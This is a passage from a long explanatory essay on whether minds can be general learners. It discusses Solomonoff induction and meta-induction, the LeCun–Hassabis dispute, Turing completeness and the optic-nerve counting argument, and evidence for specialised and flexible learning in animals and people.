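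The difference between two languages is at most a fixed number of bits, so enough data will outweigh it. Sterkenburg replies that this doesn't help with a particular finite sequence, since a suitable choice of language can make the difference as large as we like. Lattimore and Hutter expect the constants in their own bound to be only about 100 to 500 bits for a natural choice of machine. Constants that small would hardly matter to a learner with a million examples, but they could determine every guess of a learner with three. The estimate also leaves open which machines count as natural.

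### Hume's problem and Schurz's answer

Even if everyone agreed on a language, we could still ask why the patterns we have found should continue. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume considered two kinds of argument that might justify this expectation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains. A demonstrative argument, such as a proof in geometry, establishes only what must be true, and logic doesn't require the sun to rise tomorrow. An argument from experience would be circular, because it would justify trusting patterns on the grounds that trusting them has worked before. Hume did not deny that people reason this way, but he could find no justification for it.

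The mathematics alone gives no reason to trust patterns either. Belot points out that the sequences someone learns by expecting patterns to continue have the same mathematical structure as those learned by her evil twin, who expects them to break.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested the more modest aim of showing that induction will succeed if any method can. His own attempt was not convincing, but Gerhard Schurz developed the idea into *meta-induction*, which applies induction to prediction methods rather than directly to events. Suppose a farmer can consult 100 weather forecasters, one of whom reads tea leaves. She gives them all equal weight at first and updates the weights by the mixture rule, so she will end up following the tea-leaf reader if that forecaster has the best record. The regret bound guarantees that she will never be more than 6.7 bits behind the best forecaster,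 whatever the weather does.

According to an abstract quoted in the forum post *A Meta-Inductive Approach to Hume's Problem of Induction*, Schurz claims that such strategies are "approximately optimal among all accessible prediction methods in arbitrary possible worlds". The proof avoids Hume's circle because it doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. The result is also weaker than what Hume was looking for. If all 100 forecasters are useless, the farmer's predictions will be too, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the forecaster with the best record will be right tomorrow.

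### Learning a bias from experience

A learner can't avoid this problem by finding out from past tasks which bias works, because the no free lunch theorem also applies to learning to learn, as Ebtekar and colleagues showed with their toy model of evolution. The theorem still applies when the learner sees whole tasks rather than single inputs. Suppose each market stall sells yellow and green melons, and each colour is either sweet or tasteless, so a stall can have any of four labellings. A shopper has visited nine stalls, and at all nine the yellow melons were sweet and the green ones were not. If she treats every possible series of ten stalls as equally likely, all four labellings are still equally likely at the tenth. With n inputs and k outputs, the same equal weighting leaves all k^n functions equally likely for the next problem, however many earlier problems the learner has fully solved.

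Their answer builds on Schurz's. A learner can't avoid having a bias, so they propose one towards predictors that are *accessible*, meaning the learner could find or write them using short directions. The length of those directions depends on what the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. To find or write *Hamlet*, someone without a copy would need the full text, while someone with an internet connection would need only a web address. Having more material doesn't always help. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library containing every possible 410-page book, but directions to a particular book there would generally be as long as the book.

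In Ebtekar and colleagues' version of Solomonoff induction, the programs can consult everything the learner has access to. They prove that the learner's regret against a rival is at most the information about the data that the rival's program contains and the learner lacks, plus a fixed constant. A program containing next year's football results would easily beat this learner, but nobody can write that program yet. If a rival's code includes a million random digits unrelated to the data, the standard bound allows a million digits' worth of extra regret, while the new one allows almost none. The new bound is also small for the megabyte specialist, provided that the learner can download it with a short command. So with unlimited computing, a single rule could nearly match every specialist that anyone could build from the same information.

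Earlier the same year, Sterkenburg doubted that results of this kind support Occam's razor. The standard mixture can learn every computable pattern because it gives positive weight to every computable predictor. Any set of positive weights would allow this, including one that favoured long programs over many shorter ones, so it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds.

He also doubts that Solomonoff induction is a useful ideal for machine learning. With a suitable choice of language and time limit, any method that runs on a computer counts as an approximation to it. But no such approximation can learn all computable patterns, which is the ability that made Solomonoff induction attractive. He thinks the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible", and that researchers would do better to study each method's bias and where it fails.

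Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language used to describe things. Their proposal makes the choice of language less arbitrary, because a learner with access to many languages can use whichever suits the task. But learners with different information will then have different biases, so they share a method for choosing a bias rather than the bias itself. Ebtekar and colleagues claim that no realistic alternative would predict much better than this method, but not that the method is sure to predict well.

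They also think that modern AI systems may roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. One piece of evidence is a 2024 experiment in which Jordi Grau-Moya and others trained a neural network to imitate Solomonoff induction, using data from randomly generated programs. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the training data can't fully explain the network's success on new inputs, because their own theorem implies that some of the bias was there before training.

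Their proof does not account for computing time, and they leave the trade-off between time and data to other work. They recommend their rule as a target mainly for general systems with far more computing power than competing specialists. A specialist could still do better than a general system when both have the same deadline and computer.

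## Turing machines, finite brains and the counting argument

The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis in December 2025 also concerned time and memory. LeCun had said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. Hassabis replied on X that this was "just plain incorrect", as The Decoder reported. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of thing it is learning, but argued that in theory a general system's architecture can learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He called both human brains and foundation models, the large AI models behind today's chatbots, "approximate Turing Machines". According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Elon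 Musk made the same objection to LeCun's view.

LeCun answered that much of the disagreement was about vocabulary. He agreed that a properly trained person with unlimited pens and paper is Turing complete, which roughly means able to carry out any computation. But he said the issue was efficiency, and such a person would be hopelessly inefficient at most computations. He compared this with a two-layer neural network, which can in theory approximate any function but would need impractically many units for most interesting ones, so engineers use more layers.

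### What a Turing machine can do

The machine Alan Turing described in 1936 has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. To add one to a binary number, for example, the head starts at the right-hand digit and follows two rules. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). A child could follow these rules without knowing what the digits mean.

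Turing also showed that a single machine can imitate any other Turing machine. This universal machine reads the other machine's rules from its tape and follows them. This is why the same laptop can play chess and do accounts. A system is Turing complete if it could imitate every Turing machine, given unlimited memory.

Many systems that look nothing like a tape and a head are Turing complete, including some grids of cells that change according to the state of their neighbours. In *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, Elwes (2012) uses this to answer the objection that the brain isn't structured like a Turing machine, and points out that his phone isn't either. He doubts that brains can do anything a Turing machine can't, but leaves the question open.

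A device needs little to be Turing complete. The university lecture *Turing Complete* lists a finite number of states and an infinite tape, and adds that neurons could in theory run any program written in Java. No brain contains an infinite tape, which is why Hassabis wrote "approximate" and LeCun added a supply of paper. A laptop's memory is also finite, and people still call it a general-purpose computer.

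### Running a program and finding one

Hassabis infers what a system can learn from what it can run. To run a program, a system only has to follow instructions that someone else has supplied, but to learn one, it has to find the right program from examples, within any time limit it has.

The Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, could run a modern chatbot with enough extra memory and time, but left alone it would learn nothing. A person with pen and paper could run the chatbot too, but at one step per second they would need more than 300 years to do the ten billion steps that an ordinary computer does in a few seconds.

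Still, a machine that can run every program can run a learning program. A very simple one is the exhaustive search mentioned earlier, which tries every program, shortest first, until one fits the examples. Some programs never stop, so the search runs each for a limited number of steps and returns to the unfinished ones later with a higher limit.

Suppose the examples are pictures labelled "yes" or "no", and a 100-bit program would label them all correctly. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to that length. The search needs little data, because about 710 randomly chosen examples are enough to be 99% sure that every program that fits them all is right at least 90% of the time. But a computer that tested a billion billion programs every second could need 80,000 years to test them all. For a 200-bit program, which is about 25 characters of text, the search could take 10^35 years. Once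 someone has found the program, running it might take a fraction of a second.

So a system that can run any program may still be unable to find the right one in a feasible time. Hassabis's wording is slightly too strong even if time is unlimited, because Putnam proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Legg's work suggests that a weaker version does hold, in which one short program, given unlimited time, can learn every sequence that isn't astronomically slow to compute.

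In this theoretical sense, a Commodore 64 with unlimited memory and a search program is about as general as a person. Hassabis must mean more than this by "general", because he counts foundation models as approximate Turing machines too, yet he didn't think they were close to human-level AGI.

Hassabis gave better evidence in the same exchange. LeCun had used chess to show how limited people are, and Hassabis replied that it was amazing they had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. People made these things within a few thousand years, which is too short a time for exhaustive search, so their inductive biases must suit many tasks that their ancestors never faced.

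### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes a bolder claim than Hassabis. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. If we fail to understand something because we lack speed or memory, computers can supply more of both, as pencil and paper have long supplied memory. If no amount of such help were enough, part of the world would be inexplicable, and Deutsch thinks believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural. On his view, an alien or an AI might think faster than people but could not understand anything that people are in principle unable to understand.

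The linguist Noam Chomsky has long held the opposite view. He points out that a rat can learn many mazes, but not one where the correct turns follow the prime numbers. People are also products of evolution, so he expects some questions to be as far beyond us as that maze is beyond the rat. Deutsch could reply that people can use explanations and build tools, whereas explaining prime numbers to the rat would not help it.

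That reply works only once somebody has the explanation. A correct theory might fit on one page and be easy to follow, but people's inductive biases might lead them to try an enormous number of wrong theories first. Deutsch would have to count this as a lack of speed, and in a sense it is. But the search for a 200-bit program also lacks only speed, and nobody could build a computer fast enough to finish it. His claim may be true of people with unlimited time, but we can't infer from it what people will ever understand, or whether another mind with better biases would understand it sooner.

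### Counting what an eye could be asked

LeCun's other argument is a calculation. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he makes the simplifying assumption that each is either on or off. A visual task with a yes-or-no answer, such as "is there a cat?", is then a function that assigns "yes" or "no" to every pattern of active fibres. The number of patterns doubles with each extra fibre, and the number of functions grows much faster:

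| Fibres | Patterns | Yes-or-no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

LeCun then estimates how many of these functions brains could compute. He assumes a brain has 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and allows 32 bits to describe each one. Describing a brain's wiring therefore takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains. If each brain computes one function from the nerve's signals, together they compute at most that many.

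The brain's exponent has 16 digits, while the other exponent, 2^1,000,000, has 301,030. LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized" and don't notice because most of the functions they can't compute would look random to them.

His arithmetic is right, and small errors in the estimates would make no difference. It proves that all the possible brains of that size, taken together, could compute only a tiny fraction of the functions of their inputs. This rules out unlimited generality, but Hassabis had already conceded that finite systems must specialise.

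However, by the same calculation, every physical computer is extremely specialised. A system with 3.2 × 10^15 bits can't cover all the functions once it has 52 inputs. A computer that stored one bit on every atom in the observable universe would have about 10^80 bits, and it couldn't cover all the ways of sorting black-and-white pictures 17 pixels wide and 17 high. The worm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 7,000 synapses, also covers almost none of the functions. Because the worm, the person and the universe-sized computer all count as specialised in this sense, the description can't be used to tell which of them is more general.

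Nor could anyone ask a person to compute most of these functions. A typical one has no description much shorter than a list of its 2^1,000,000 answers, so nobody could write down the task or check the results. The tasks that someone could describe in a 100-terabyte file are fewer than the brains in LeCun's estimate. The count therefore leaves open whether the right wiring could handle every task that anyone will ever state.

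The counting argument doesn't even exclude a brain that could give any labels to everything its owner sees. Someone who saw ten new images a second for 80 years, without sleeping, would see about 25 billion. There are 2^(25 billion) ways to label them "yes" or "no", and the exponent in LeCun's estimate for the brain is more than 100,000 times as large. Real brains surely can't learn arbitrary labels for 25 billion images, but showing that would take an experiment.

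The count has the same weakness as the uniform average, because it gives a patternless function as much weight as face recognition. The functions that people and computers do handle are a special kind. Tomaso Poggio, who studies learning theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls one of their features sparse compositionality (*BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired). A function that a computer can evaluate efficiently can be built from simple functions that each depend on only a few variables. For example, whether an odd number of nerve fibres are active depends on all million of them, but a computer can work it out in 999,999 steps, each combining two bits. Almost none of the functions in LeCun's count can be broken down into a feasible number of steps.

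### The sliver and the blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues responded to Hassabis's objection in their February 2026 paper. LeCun is a co-author, as is Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, a host of the podcast where the dispute began, so the paper restates LeCun's side of the argument. The researchers deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They interpret Hassabis's general intelligence as the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources, and they say people have neither general nor universal intelligence.

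They also call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are approximately Turing complete. LeCun had granted this in December for a trained person with unlimited paper, but a brain on its own lacks that storage. Their main reply is that Turing completeness doesn't matter, because people with finite memory, time and attention can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems", and feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

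They are right about the resources, which Hassabis's "given enough time" leaves out. Their claim about the sliver of possible problems is less persuasive. If "possible problems" means all functions, the claim repeats the optic-nerve count. If it means problems that someone might want to solve, they need evidence about those problems, which the count doesn't provide.

LeCun's best example of a blind spot comes from an earlier interview. People describe a container of gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, and ignore almost everything about how the individual molecules move. He suggested that this movement could have strong structure that people aren't wired to perceive. This partly answers the objection that nobody could pose most tasks, since a task can arise in nature without anyone writing it down. The world may be full of such patterns, but counting functions doesn't make that any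 more likely. Some blind spots may be permanent, but people have overcome others by building instruments that detect what they can't perceive, such as radio waves and the calls that bats use to find their way.

In the same interview, LeCun made a much better argument, based on the optic nerve. He imagined cutting the nerve in infancy and reconnecting its million fibres in a random but fixed order. Signals from neighbouring points in the world would then reach distant parts of the visual cortex, where neurons connect mainly to others nearby. LeCun was sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

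Unlike most of the functions in his count, this is a task someone could pose. A list of which fibre goes where would take only about 2.3 megabytes, and a computer with that list could unscramble the picture at once. No information has been lost, so if the child couldn't learn to see normally, the cause would be a built-in expectation that neighbouring signals belong together. That would be specialisation in the ordinary sense, but it is uncertain how much it would limit the child. Goldblum and colleagues trained an image network on tables, where its built-in assumption about neighbours was also wrong, and it still learned to predict well.

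## Specialised and flexible learning in animals and people

LeCun's child with the scrambled optic nerve is imaginary, but researchers have run many real experiments on how much built-in expectations limit learning. These experiments test B1 and B2, the premises that animals and people are specialised. Specialisation can be mild, where a learner picks up some things faster than others, or severe, where it can't learn some things at all.

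### What rats blame for feeling sick

Until the 1960s, many psychologists believed that learning followed the same rules everywhere, so they could discover those rules by watching rats press levers or pigeons peck at keys. As Domjan recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (2015), Keller and Marian Breland, who trained raccoons, ducks, chickens and piglets for amusement parks, were among the first to report that their animals kept breaking these rules. For instance, raccoons that were supposed to drop coins into a box would rub them together instead.

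The psychologist John Garcia came across a bigger problem while studying low doses of radiation. His rats drank less than usual in the radiation chamber, where the water bottles were plastic, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. He suspected they were reacting to a slight difference in taste.

In 1966, Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats water sweetened with saccharin, and each lick set off a light and a noise. They then made some of the rats sick, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been sick avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite. If the taste had just been easier to notice, both groups would have avoided it more than the light and noise.

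But the experiment had no control groups. Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland pointed out in 1976 that sickness might make rats wary of any taste for a while, and shocks might make them wary of any light or noise, without the rats connecting one event with another. Miller and Domjan confirmed this effect in 1981, then designed a test that controlled for it. Each trained rat experienced a single pairing, such as a taste followed by sickness. The next day it had the other unpleasant experience, in this case a shock, with no taste or light beforehand, so that all the trained rats had been through both before the test. The rats almost completely stopped drinking if a light had come before the shock or a taste before the sickness. They showed no sign of having learned to connect a light with sickness or a taste with a shock.

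Domjan and his colleagues found the same bias in one-day-old rats. They used the feel of cardboard instead of a light, because newborn rats can't yet see or hear. Rats that young have had almost no chance to learn what usually makes them sick, so the bias is probably inherited.

Other researchers, however, have used shocks to teach rats to avoid a taste, although under very different conditions. This suggests that rats have a strong prior about which pairings to expect, rather than a fixed rule that would prevent them from ever learning an unexpected one.

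### Birds that hide their food

Some birds hide seeds in autumn and live on them through the winter. In *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*, Balda and Kamil compare four such species from the same Arizona mountains. Clark's nutcracker lives highest up, where the winters are hardest, and has a pouch under its tongue that can hold 95 pine seeds. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays depend heavily on their stores, while western scrub jays and Mexican jays live lower down and depend on them less.

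Balda and Kamil predicted that the birds that relied most on stored food would be best at remembering locations. They and their colleagues let the birds hide seeds in sand-filled holes in the floor of a room, then let them back in to dig. In one experiment, the bird had to find the right hole in each group of six, so random digging would have averaged 2.5 mistakes per seed. All four species made fewer mistakes than this even after 250 days, but nutcrackers and pinyon jays were the most accurate overall.

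Olson (1995), in *Performance of 4 Seed-Caching Corvid Species in Operant Tests*, found that nutcrackers remembered a spot's position far better than three kinds of jay did, but that the four species did not differ significantly in remembering its colour. In the colour test, each bird pecked a red or green spot on a screen, waited, and then had to peck the other colour. The wait grew by 0.1 seconds after each correct answer and shrank by 0.2 seconds after each mistake, so it tended to settle where the bird was right two times in three. If nutcrackers were simply cleverer than the jays, or calmer in a laboratory, they should have done better on both tests.

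This is good evidence that nutcrackers have a specialised memory, though not one only for seeds, since it also worked for spots on a screen. But nutcrackers don't do better in every test of location memory. Gould-Beierle (2000), in *A comparison of four corvid species*, found that pinyon jays and scrub jays outperformed them in a maze. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* describes the early comparisons between food-storing species and others as equivocal, and points out that differences between the animals' bodies can also affect their scores.

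Another family of birds, the tits and chickadees, includes species that store food and species that don't. *Adding the neuro to cognition* cites evidence that chickadees are worse at retrieving their stored food after damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps animals remember places. Brodin (2025), in *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, reports that the most specialised storers have an average of 2.25 cubic millimetres of hippocampus per gram of body weight. Species that store a moderate amount have only 1.17, close to the 1.04 in species that don't store food.

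The great tit does not store food, and it seems to be the best problem-solver in the tit family. In one experiment, birds watched another bird lift a cloth to reach mealworms, and great tits learned to do the same much faster than food-storing marsh tits. They were also better than marsh tits at remembering where they had seen other birds hide food. In Britain, great tits and blue tits learned to open milk bottles, and researchers estimated that they had invented this independently in at least 89 places. Brodin thinks there is a trade-off between spatial memory and this kind of inventiveness. Whether or not he is right, the great tit shows that natural selection can favour flexibility.

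### A form of learning that one bat lacks

Ratcliffe, Fenton and Galef (2003), in *An exception to the rule*, report a more severe kind of specialisation in the common vampire bat, which lives entirely on blood. They gave four species of bat food with a new flavour and then made them sick. Two fruit-eating species and one insect-eating species avoided the flavour afterwards, but the vampire bats showed no significant aversion to it, whether the injection that made them sick came immediately or an hour later. According to Science News' *Vampire bats don’t learn from bad lunch*, the vampire bats had drunk cow's blood containing citric acid, a flavour that earlier tests had shown they could detect.

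Animals that drink only blood probably don't encounter poisonous food, so the researchers think vampire bats may have lost an ability they had no use for. *The role of past experience in development of feeding behavior* still describes them as flexible foragers, with some of the largest brains for their body size of any bat.

The gap is surprising because learning to avoid a taste is otherwise common. Ratcliffe and colleagues note that researchers have observed it in molluscs, insects, birds and mammals. Sea slugs, honeybees, rats and people also share a more basic ability to learn that one event signals another, and some details of this learning match across species. For example, a rat that already knows a noise signals a shock learns little about a light that later comes on with the noise, because the light adds no information. Psychologists call this blocking and have also found it in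 pigeons and people. Animals therefore seem to share some rules of learning but start with different expectations about which things go together.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

People also start with expectations. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on them, using a computer game in which a small figure has to fetch a key and reach a door without touching spikes or an angry pink creature. The researchers didn't tell the players the goal. They then changed how the game looked but not how it worked, and gave each version to 120 new players.

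| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Dummy blocks everywhere, so that real objects don't stand out | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
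| All these kinds of cue hidden | 20 | 40 |

Many people gave up on the last version, even though the researchers more than doubled the pay, so the average of 20 minutes may understate how hard it was. The researchers then made the game even harder by also reversing gravity and scrambling the keys. They struggled to finish this version themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

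This is strong evidence that people are specialised in the mild sense, but the most important expectations were the most general. Players relied more on assuming that objects that stand out are worth investigating and that similar-looking objects behave alike than on knowing what keys and spikes are for. Those assumptions are useful in a forest, a kitchen or a laboratory. Players also learned quickly without some of their usual cues. In a smaller game, they needed about 3,000 key presses with normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while a learning program of the time needed about 4 million with either.

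Expectations can also mislead people. In another of the games, the screen showed a robot and a princess, and the empty space contained hidden rewards. The 30 people who played assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 collection, which come without instructions. In 37 of the 144 successful plays they analysed, the player compared something in the game to something outside it. One person, for instance, took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, then changed their mind after trying it. But of the 1,425 times a player correctly identified one of a game's rules, only 57 came before the rule had first taken effect.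 In the rest, the player had at least had a chance to see the rule in action.

The games rely on basic ideas about objects and space, so the recordings don't show how people would manage without those ideas. The recordings also leave out people who failed. *Language and Experience* (2025) gives a better idea of how often people succeed. Its median participants solved nine of ten new games within ten lives. But in a game that required rapid planning to protect allies, the median player completed no levels, while a computer model completed four.

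### Faces, language and the case for modules

Brain scans and brain injuries also provide evidence for specialisation. In 1997, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues described an area on the underside of the brain that responds much more to faces than to other objects. Damage in this part of the brain can leave people unable to recognise their own family, though they can still recognise a chair or a car. Other areas, mostly on the left, respond strongly to language but hardly at all to arithmetic. Some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still do sums and play chess.

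Specialised brain areas may not be fully formed at birth. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave an influential account of specialised mental systems, or *modules*, in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. A module deals with one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and uses little of what the person knows. For example, two equal lines can look different in length because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but reasoning in general was not, because almost anything a person knows might be relevant to what they should believe.

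The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby went much further, arguing that the mind consists largely of modules that evolved to solve particular problems our ancestors faced, such as choosing a mate, avoiding poison or spotting cheats. They thought that no single method could solve both the problem of choosing a mate and that of choosing food, because the signs of a good mate don't help in choosing food. They also argued that a learner without built-in guidance would have far too many possibilities to consider. Every learner does need a bias, but it doesn't follow that each problem needs its own.

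Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, but usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. About three quarters get it right when the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18 and the cards show people's drinks and ages. Cosmides got similar results with unfamiliar social rules from imaginary cultures, and concluded that people have a module for detecting cheats.

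Fodor replied that the two puzzles aren't equivalent. In the first, people have to find out whether a rule is true, while in the second they take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it. People also scored highly on puzzles that had nothing to do with cheating when Dan Sperber and colleagues made it clearer which cases mattered. A mind made only of modules would also face the problem of deciding which one should handle a new situation, much as the hypothetical switchboard has to choose among its hundred programs.

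Even if Cosmides and Tooby are right, a mind with many modules isn't necessarily narrow. Like Kelly, they compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, but they thought each tool was good at its own job and that having so many made people flexible.

### Reading, flying and rewired brains

Evolution can't have given people a module for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people couldn't read until recently. Yet people who learn to read develop a brain area that responds to written words, in nearly the same place whatever script they use. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposes that reading takes over part of the brain that evolved to recognise objects. The brain's layout therefore affects how people read without preventing them from learning to.

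Algebra and flying are even less likely to have modules of their own. A pilot in cloud can't rely on the sense of balance that her ancestors used on the ground, because she may feel level when she is turning. She has to learn to trust her instruments instead. The need for training shows that her built-in expectations are still there, but they don't stop her from flying.

Some parts of the brain help with many kinds of task. In 2013, Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people doing seven different tasks, including arithmetic and holding information in memory. Across the tasks, some areas at the front and towards the back of the brain were generally more active when the task was harder. Duncan calls these areas the multiple-demand network. They may be the closest thing people have to general-purpose machinery, but the scans don't show what these areas do. They might have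 one narrow function, such as keeping track of the current goal, that most hard tasks require.

Experiments that change the brain's inputs come closer to LeCun's thought experiment. Mriganka Sur's laboratory operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. The ferrets could use this area to see, though less sharply than normal. However, the fibres kept much of their spatial order, so signals from neighbouring points in the world still arrived close together, an advantage LeCun's imaginary child would not have.

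The same is true of an early experiment in *sensory substitution*, delivering information from one sense through another. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a camera to a grid of 400 vibrating points on the back of a chair. With practice, blind people who sat in the chair could recognise objects such as a telephone from the pattern on their skin. This shows that the brain can learn to use pictures that arrive through touch, but the signals were still laid out as a picture.

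### Learning to echolocate

Finding objects by sound is a harder test of flexibility, because echoes don't reach the ears laid out as a picture. Some blind people find their way by clicking with their mouths and listening for the echoes, though Goldfeder and colleagues give echolocation as an example of something that many animals can do and people can't do at a high level. *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance* (Thaler, De Vos and colleagues, 2019) reports that eight blind people who had echolocated every day for more than three years could detect a change of 3 centimetres in the distance of an object 50 centimetres away.

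Adults can also learn the skill from scratch. In *Human click-based echolocation*, Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021) trained 14 sighted and 12 blind people, aged 21 to 79, in 20 sessions over ten weeks. They learned to tell which of two discs was larger, judge the angle of a board, and find their way through virtual mazes. Both groups improved considerably on every measure, and in some cases did about as well as experts who had used echolocation daily for more than ten years. Neither age nor blindness limited how quickly people improved, and they could apply the skill to tasks they hadn't practised.

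Many people can echolocate a little without training. In the live tests reported in *Effectiveness of different sounds in human echolocation in live tests*, all but two of the 26 participants did better than chance, although some were novices with healthy eyesight. Experience still helps. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation* found that blind experts located echoes more accurately than sighted novices.

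*Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults* (Norman, Hartley and Thaler, 2024) reports brain scans of the people from the ten-week course, taken before and after their training. After training, the primary visual area responded more to echoes in the blind and sighted participants combined. The researchers find this hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain strictly divides such areas among the senses.

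None of these people could catch a moth in the dark as a bat can, so Goldfeder and colleagues are right if "a high level" means a bat's level. But these people did learn to echolocate, in only 40 to 60 hours, so the example shows a limit to how well people can do it.

### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

The same distinction applies to chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Carlsen is "not objectively good at chess" because computers play so much better. Perfect play is an objective standard, but nobody knows what it is except in positions with very few pieces left. If a player is bad at chess whenever a much stronger player is possible, today's best program may be bad at it too.

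Judging Carlsen by how quickly he learns would be more consistent with Goldfeder and colleagues' own goal for AI. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that overtook the best existing chess engine in 2017, learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself. Someone who played 20 games a day for 50 years would play 365,000, less than a hundredth as many. Carlsen therefore learns far faster per game, but AlphaZero learned in far less time, training for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips.

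Carlsen also had help from other players, which AlphaZero didn't. Yudkowsky makes this point about Go in MIRI's reply to Chollet. Human Go players learn from a huge stock of past games and from stronger opponents, and he doubts that even the most talented person could reinvent the game alone and then beat a first-dan professional, the lowest professional rank. Much of what looks like one person's ability to learn is therefore an ability to learn from other people. This ability is a kind of specialisation, but people can use it to learn skills as different as chess, surgery and carpentry.

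Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that it has been hard to make computers do things people find easy, such as walking, and easy to make them do things people find hard, such as playing chess. The paradox is a good reason not to judge a task's difficulty by how hard it feels, but it would be evidence that the human mind is narrow only if people couldn't learn the hard tasks at all.

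### A human brain in an octopus's body

Chollet's thought experiment about a newborn human brain in an octopus's body is difficult to assess, partly because most of an octopus's neurons are outside its central brain, many of them in its arms. Yudkowsky left open whether the part of the human brain that controls movement could adapt, but he also questioned why this would matter. He expected that people sitting at a console with "a weird octopus-like robot" would learn to control it better than that part of the brain could by itself, because they would use their whole intelligence, as they do when they learn to drive a car or fly an aeroplane. He added that they could use machine learning to work out how to control the arms, perhaps with Chollet's software, Keras.

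A 2021 experiment by Paulina Kieliba, Tamar Makin and colleagues gives his prediction some support. They fitted people with an extra robotic thumb, which the wearers controlled by pressing with their toes. After five days of training, people could use it to build a tower of blocks with one hand while doing arithmetic. Controlling one extra thumb is much easier than controlling eight boneless arms, but humans didn't evolve to do either.

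Yudkowsky's other reply was that people solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, "which is why we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't". But walking on the Moon takes a spacesuit and a spacecraft, which thousands of people worked to design and build. Chollet was asking what a single brain can do with its built-in equipment, while Yudkowsky was asking what educated adults can do with tools and one another's help. An infant's reflexes may well be useless in an octopus's body, but people can still be much more adaptable than octopuses.

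Chollet also relied on reports of children who grew up in the wild and never learned language, but studies of deaf people provide better evidence. Elissa Newport found in 1990 that people who first learned American Sign Language after age 12 had a weaker grasp of its grammar, even after using it for 30 years, than people who had signed from birth. People who miss out on language as children therefore can't fully make up for it as adults.

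Yudkowsky accepts that human brains need certain experiences in childhood. He explains this by saying that a species tends to evolve genes that depend on whatever is always present in its environment. Children always had light and other people around them, so natural selection did not favour brains that could develop without them. He thinks that if one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, people would probably have evolved a visual system that could develop properly without light.

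### From evolved minds to possible ones

If that explanation is right, it weakens B4, the premise that known minds are a fair guide to possible ones. Yudkowsky argues that we can't infer "from the lack of an evolved solution that such a solution was impossible". Evolution also has to proceed by gradual improvements, and he points out that no easy series of them leads to steel bones or wheels. Animals never evolved either, but engineers still build skyscrapers and cars.

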